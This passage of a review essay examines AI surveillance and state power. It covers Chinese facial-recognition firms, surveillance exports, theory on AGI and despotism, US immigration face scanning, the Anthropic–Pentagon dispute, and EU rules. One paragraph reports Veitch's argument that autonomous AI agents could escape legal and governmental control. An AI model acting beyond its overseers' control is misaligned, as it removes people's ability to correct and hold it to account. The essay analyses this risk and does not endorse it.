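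The gain in exports was smaller than it sounds, because only 1 per cent of firms with such a police contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The software figures count registered products and major upgrades, most of which were modest improvements. An algorithm sorted the products by intended customer with a median accuracy of 72 per cent, so the commercial share is approximate.

An earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), explains why police work might help a company sell to shops. Facial recognition needs enormous amounts of video, which the police have. The same data, or an algorithm trained on it, can serve both a police system and a shop's system, whereas an engineer cannot work on both at the same time. To separate the value of the data from the value of the money and connections that contracts also bring, the paper compares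 police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras and in prefectures with few. Contracts that came with more data led to about two more commercial products over three years than those that came with less.

These papers are a partial answer to the doubts Acemoglu raised in 2019 about innovation under despotism. But facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because a police state collects exactly the data the technology needs. The results do not show that repression would help a country develop medicines or computer chips. The economists also studied only facial-recognition firms, so they could not tell whether the boom drew money and talent away from other fields.

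The results are evidence that unrest leads to police contracts and that contracts lead to more software. They do not establish a self-sustaining cycle, which would also require showing that the new software made the police better at preventing unrest. The cycle might weaken itself, since police who buy AI in response to unrest will have less reason to buy more if it works.

### Exports: supply or demand?

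If police contracts help Chinese firms sell abroad, entrenchment could spread to other countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and American companies to 57.

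The larger difference is in which countries buy. Taken as a group, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after allowing for China's exports of other advanced technology. American exports were not biased towards this group.

Sheena Greitens, a political scientist who studies China's surveillance exports, has emphasised buyers' demand rather than a push from China. The timing of imports fits that view. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the chance had not risen beforehand. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way. Chinese aid did not explain who bought the technology, and unrest did not bring more Chinese investment in construction. Supply may still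 matter, because Chinese products may be better suited to repression and the Chinese government may subsidise them. The data could not test either possibility.

The political effects are harder to establish. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the imports caused the decline, because they think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control. The same governments also bought Chinese weapons when unrest rose. Imports of American AI were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline. In mature democracies, imports of Chinese AI were not associated with any erosion of elections.

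The economists also found that only 1 of 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with lower imports. A gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so it is only weak evidence of entrenchment. The main comparisons also group weak democracies with autocracies, so they do not separate exit from entrenchment.

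### Can tight control and innovation last together?

Jennifer Lind explains more broadly how China combined repression with innovation. *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (Bequelin 2026), a review of her book, describes "smart authoritarianism" as controlling society without stifling the people who develop new products. The state plans, subsidises industry and trains engineers, but it leaves businesses some freedom and keeps repression at a low intensity. Lind counts cheaper production and new uses for existing inventions as innovation, so China does not have to lead in every science for the system to succeed.

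Bequelin doubts that "low-intensity" describes a country that carried out the crackdown in Xinjiang. He also argues that a government can relax control safely only if it can track social conditions accurately and in real time. Smart authoritarianism would then require surveillance, because rulers need it to learn where they can safely be lenient. This is plausible only where fear and censorship have not distorted the information.

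The main reply to Lind is that Xi Jinping has been abandoning the formula. Under Xi, the state treats more and more of life, including the economy, as a matter of security. According to Bequelin, Lind acknowledges that this is beginning to produce the familiar problems of autocracies that stifle innovation. The finding that police contracts help facial-recognition firms does not contradict this, because a policy can help companies that sell to the police while harming entrepreneurs who fear arrest or confiscation.

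Yang also thinks that China may return to harsher rule. Economic growth had made heavy repression less necessary, but it is slowing while people's expectations remain high, so the Party has less to offer them. Technology has also made coercion more effective, so the state might rely more on surveillance.

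## Since 2023: whether AI could push democracies towards despotism

The evidence from China concerns a state that was already despotic. There is more theory than data on whether AI could push a free society out of the corridor. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use Acemoglu and Robinson's framework to examine this question in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could do much of a government's office work as well as watch people. They fear it could lead either to despotism or to the collapse of the state's authority.

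### What AGI could change in government

Bullock and colleagues borrow the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility, which is how easily a state can see and measure its population. Birth registers and financial reports make people legible to the state, and AGI would extend this to much of daily life by making monitoring cheap. Police now mostly look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI model could analyse every feed live.

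Cheap monitoring would also change how states enforce laws. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police officers can overlook this when people do it, but the software made every case visible to the regulator. Bullock and colleagues worry that the state would perfectly enforce laws that only work if officers use their judgement. Selective enforcement may threaten liberty more. If the state can see everyone's minor offences, officials can choose whom to punish, which is close to the power to harm people at will.

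Officials' discretion is also a check on rulers, because caseworkers, inspectors and police officers can bend a rule or delay or refuse an order. Bullock and colleagues expect "artificial bureaucrats" to take over many of these officials' decisions because they would be cheaper and often better. For example, the American tax authority audits many low earners who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But unless somebody builds in ways for others to have a say, control would pass to the few people who direct the system. Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model leaves out this danger because it treats the state as a single player, whereas a ruler whose software always follows orders gains power over the civil service as well as the public.

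AGI could also change how citizens influence the government. It could summarise the views of millions of people, or give each citizen a "digital twin", a model of their preferences that votes or comments for them. Bullock and colleagues ask whether the twins would be accurate, whether someone could manipulate them and whether people would lose some dignity by delegating their part in politics. The theory of the corridor suggests another problem, because it holds that society's power depends on people organising, and twins would let people tell the government what they want without organising. The government could therefore know far more about what people want while people became less able to insist on it.

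The opposite danger is an Absent Leviathan. If individuals, companies and criminal groups adopt AGI faster than the government does, they could hide their dealings in financial structures too complex to follow, or coordinate insurgencies. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than any government agency could track. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate whether the state or society would gain faster, so their paper does not establish which danger is more likely.

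### A state that needs its citizens less

Society could also lose power without any surveillance, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States have listened to their citizens partly because they need them. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from AI profits. If it also did most of the policing and fighting, rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government would then lose less by ignoring people or taking away their rights.

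Kulveit and colleagues extend Harari's point about workers' economic importance to the state's need for taxes and loyal security forces. If AI made the state less dependent on its people in these ways, strikes, tax revolts and refusals to serve would gain society less in the contest model, even if people were as well organised as ever. Elections might continue but have less effect on what the state does.

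Their main comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments need little tax from their citizens, the citizens take less part in politics. The governments can also use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a state's independence from its citizens entrenches despots than that it makes free societies despotic.

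Voting also gives people influence that does not depend on their usefulness. Politicians court pensioners, who mostly do no paid work and will never serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that democratic institutions protect pensioners, and that those institutions arose because states needed workers and soldiers. The disagreement is then over whether the institutions can survive once that need has gone, which no country has yet tested. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so people probably still have most of the economic leverage that Kulveit and colleagues worry they will lose.

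### Could AI weaken states instead?

Hammond had earlier argued, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), that AI would probably weaken liberal governments. He starts by observing that AI spreads much faster through the private sector than through government. Constitutional rights also restrain the state more than they restrain companies. If AI made lie detection nearly perfect, an accused person could still refuse a test under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Hammond expects the most extreme monitoring to move into private hands and governments to lose ground to the rest of society. Private groups might then provide order themselves.

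He does not find this reassuring, because governments that saw AI as a threat to their sovereignty would be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". A country could therefore become despotic because its government felt it was losing control.

AI would strengthen society in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense only if it helped ordinary people organise and the state could not buy what private companies have. But employers who use AI to read workers' faces make organising harder, and American agencies already buy a great deal from private companies. Even Hammond's historical evidence partly supports the view that technology strengthens the state. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and the telegraph helped the federal bureaucracy grow because politicians could monitor distant officials.

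Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI agents will escape the control of law altogether, which implies that dictators have more to fear from AI than they think. Authoritarian states rule through threats and appeals to loyalty, but the police cannot frighten or imprison a program, and its loyalty to the Party would only be simulated. Agents can also cross borders easily. Automation could leave many workers redundant and angry under a regime that depends on economic growth for its legitimacy.

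This would make dictators less secure only if they came to depend on agents they could not control, and the software in Xinjiang was not such an agent. Kulveit and colleagues think software's lack of human motives helps rulers, because software that rulers control would not build a rival power base or refuse an order for reasons of conscience. Veitch's argument about loyalty mostly fails if governments can control their AI. If they cannot, dictators may become weaker without society becoming stronger. Democracies would be in trouble too, and Veitch himself thinks they are no better able to hold AI to account.

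### Face scans and shared records in the United States

American immigration enforcement is a more concrete test. Agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Minnesota early in 2026, when the government sent thousands of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to the state. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests and cost the city and its residents $700 million.

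Gurmu and colleagues oppose the app and argue that it extends ICE's reach to citizens as well as immigrants. They also cite Human Rights Watch's finding that frightened residents stayed at home for weeks. But Human Rights Watch attributed that fear to the agents' excessive and unpredictable use of force, so it is unclear how much the app contributed to it.

A scan is more useful to the state when agencies share their records. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026), Kimery reports that court documents from a Maine lawsuit over people who observe ICE's operations show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's screening at the border. Palantir, the data company whose software holds the records, is expanding its case management, biometrics and analytics. If observers expect trouble at the border, fewer people will be willing to watch agents,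 which will weaken society's monitoring of the state. ICE also plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face, as Cox reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026).

No federal statute deals specifically with facial recognition by police or immigration agents. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the courts have not settled whether scanning a face in the street is a search. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies keep on citizens and permanent residents, but it has broad exemptions for law enforcement.

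Illinois and Chicago challenged the scanning in court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 12 January, objects to capturing and retaining biometric data, as well as to roving patrols and arrests without warrants. Almost eleven months later, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed what appears to be the same suit. She ruled that the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not established their right to sue, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). A ruling on those grounds does not decide whether the scans are lawful. She gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to file again. She also said she did not condone the administration's actions, as Raw Story reported in *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026).

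Citizens did better when they defended a tool of their own. The government pressed Apple to remove Eyes Up, an app for tracking ICE, from its App Store. A judge found that this probably violated the app creator's free speech rights, and the government settled, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026).

On this evidence, the United States has not left the corridor, since people can still sue the government and sometimes win. But the response to face scanning has been slower than the technology. Agents used the app across a state, and ICE planned a much wider rollout, while the main legal challenge produced no decision on whether the practice was lawful.

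### When an AI company refuses

Anthropic's contract terms barred the American military from using its Claude models for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, and the dispute ended a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Allowing only lawful uses is a weaker limit than it sounds, because American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a language model could help combine such records into a profile of almost anyone.

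The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation unlawful retaliation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Her order blocked the government from telling other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

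A month later, in a parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude was a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

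Anthropic's refusal was a real but fragile check, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor and other suppliers have now seen that refusing can harm a company. A company's decision is also not the same as the power of society, because ordinary people have no say in its contracts and the company could change them at any time.

### Language models used for surveillance

AI laboratories have also documented attempts to use their models for surveillance. In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI described accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media. The users said the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. The tool seemed to run on other companies' models.

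In October 2025 OpenAI reported that another user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, had asked for help planning a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. The Xinjiang police were already matching records in much the same way, so the language model only made such a system easier to plan.

OpenAI banned the accounts, but it could not verify that the authorities had used either tool. Bans also do little to stop someone who can download another model and run it privately. The reports are good evidence that people working on Chinese surveillance want to use language models, but weaker evidence that the models have made surveillance more effective.

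### The European Union's rules

The European Union legislated on live facial recognition before police in most member states used it routinely. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using it in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the country must have a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve. In an emergency, police can start first and ask for approval within 24 hours.

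The Act also bans systems that predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, whether that person will commit a crime. It does not generally ban forecasts of where crime will occur. The Act also lets software support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", an officer may be able to escape the ban by adding a relevant fact.

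The EU's AI Act has other large gaps. Police can search recorded footage under looser rules than those for live recognition, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these looser rules. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The ban on live recognition might not stop an officer from scanning people with a phone, because it concerns identification at a distance, without the person's active involvement.

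Hungary soon tested the European rules. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later announced that they would not penalise the marchers. The rules had not prevented the government from threatening marchers with facial recognition, but the size of the crowd made the threat hard to carry out.

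### Six systems in democracies and dictatorships

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from planning to current use, using public records, audits and investigative reports.

| System | A weakness they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras, United States | Police give vague reasons for searches | Still expanding |
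| Facial-recognition vans, Britain | Officers have wide discretion and no specific law limits them | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck welfare-fraud checks, Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | The city dismantled it |
| Lavender military targeting, Gaza | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking a target | Israel has reportedly stopped using it |
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Arbitrary signs of suspicion led to mass detention | Still expanding |
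| Sfera face payment, Moscow metro | Police used it to detain protesters | Still expanding |

Sania and colleagues conclude that the features that enable authoritarian practices appear in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that they do not require highly capable AI. This is evidence that a democratic constitution does not guarantee a safe system. It does not show that the danger is equal everywhere, because the researchers looked for features that enable repression and left those that might restrain it to future work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, they measured part of the state's power and very little of society's.

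The American cameras are especially hard to control because no single authority runs them. Flock operates in more than 6,000 cities, and businesses and residents' associations own much of the data. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws that restrict use of the data. Private monitoring here gives the state more data to search, whereas Hammond expected it to weaken the state. The courts may not help much. In September 2026 appeals judges seemed reluctant to revive a suit by two residents against the Illinois State Police's number-plate cameras, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit*.

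Amsterdam is the only case in the study where a public authority formally dismantled a system. The city had piloted SlimmeCheck, worked with outside evaluators and published the results, so officials learned about the bias before they depended on the software.
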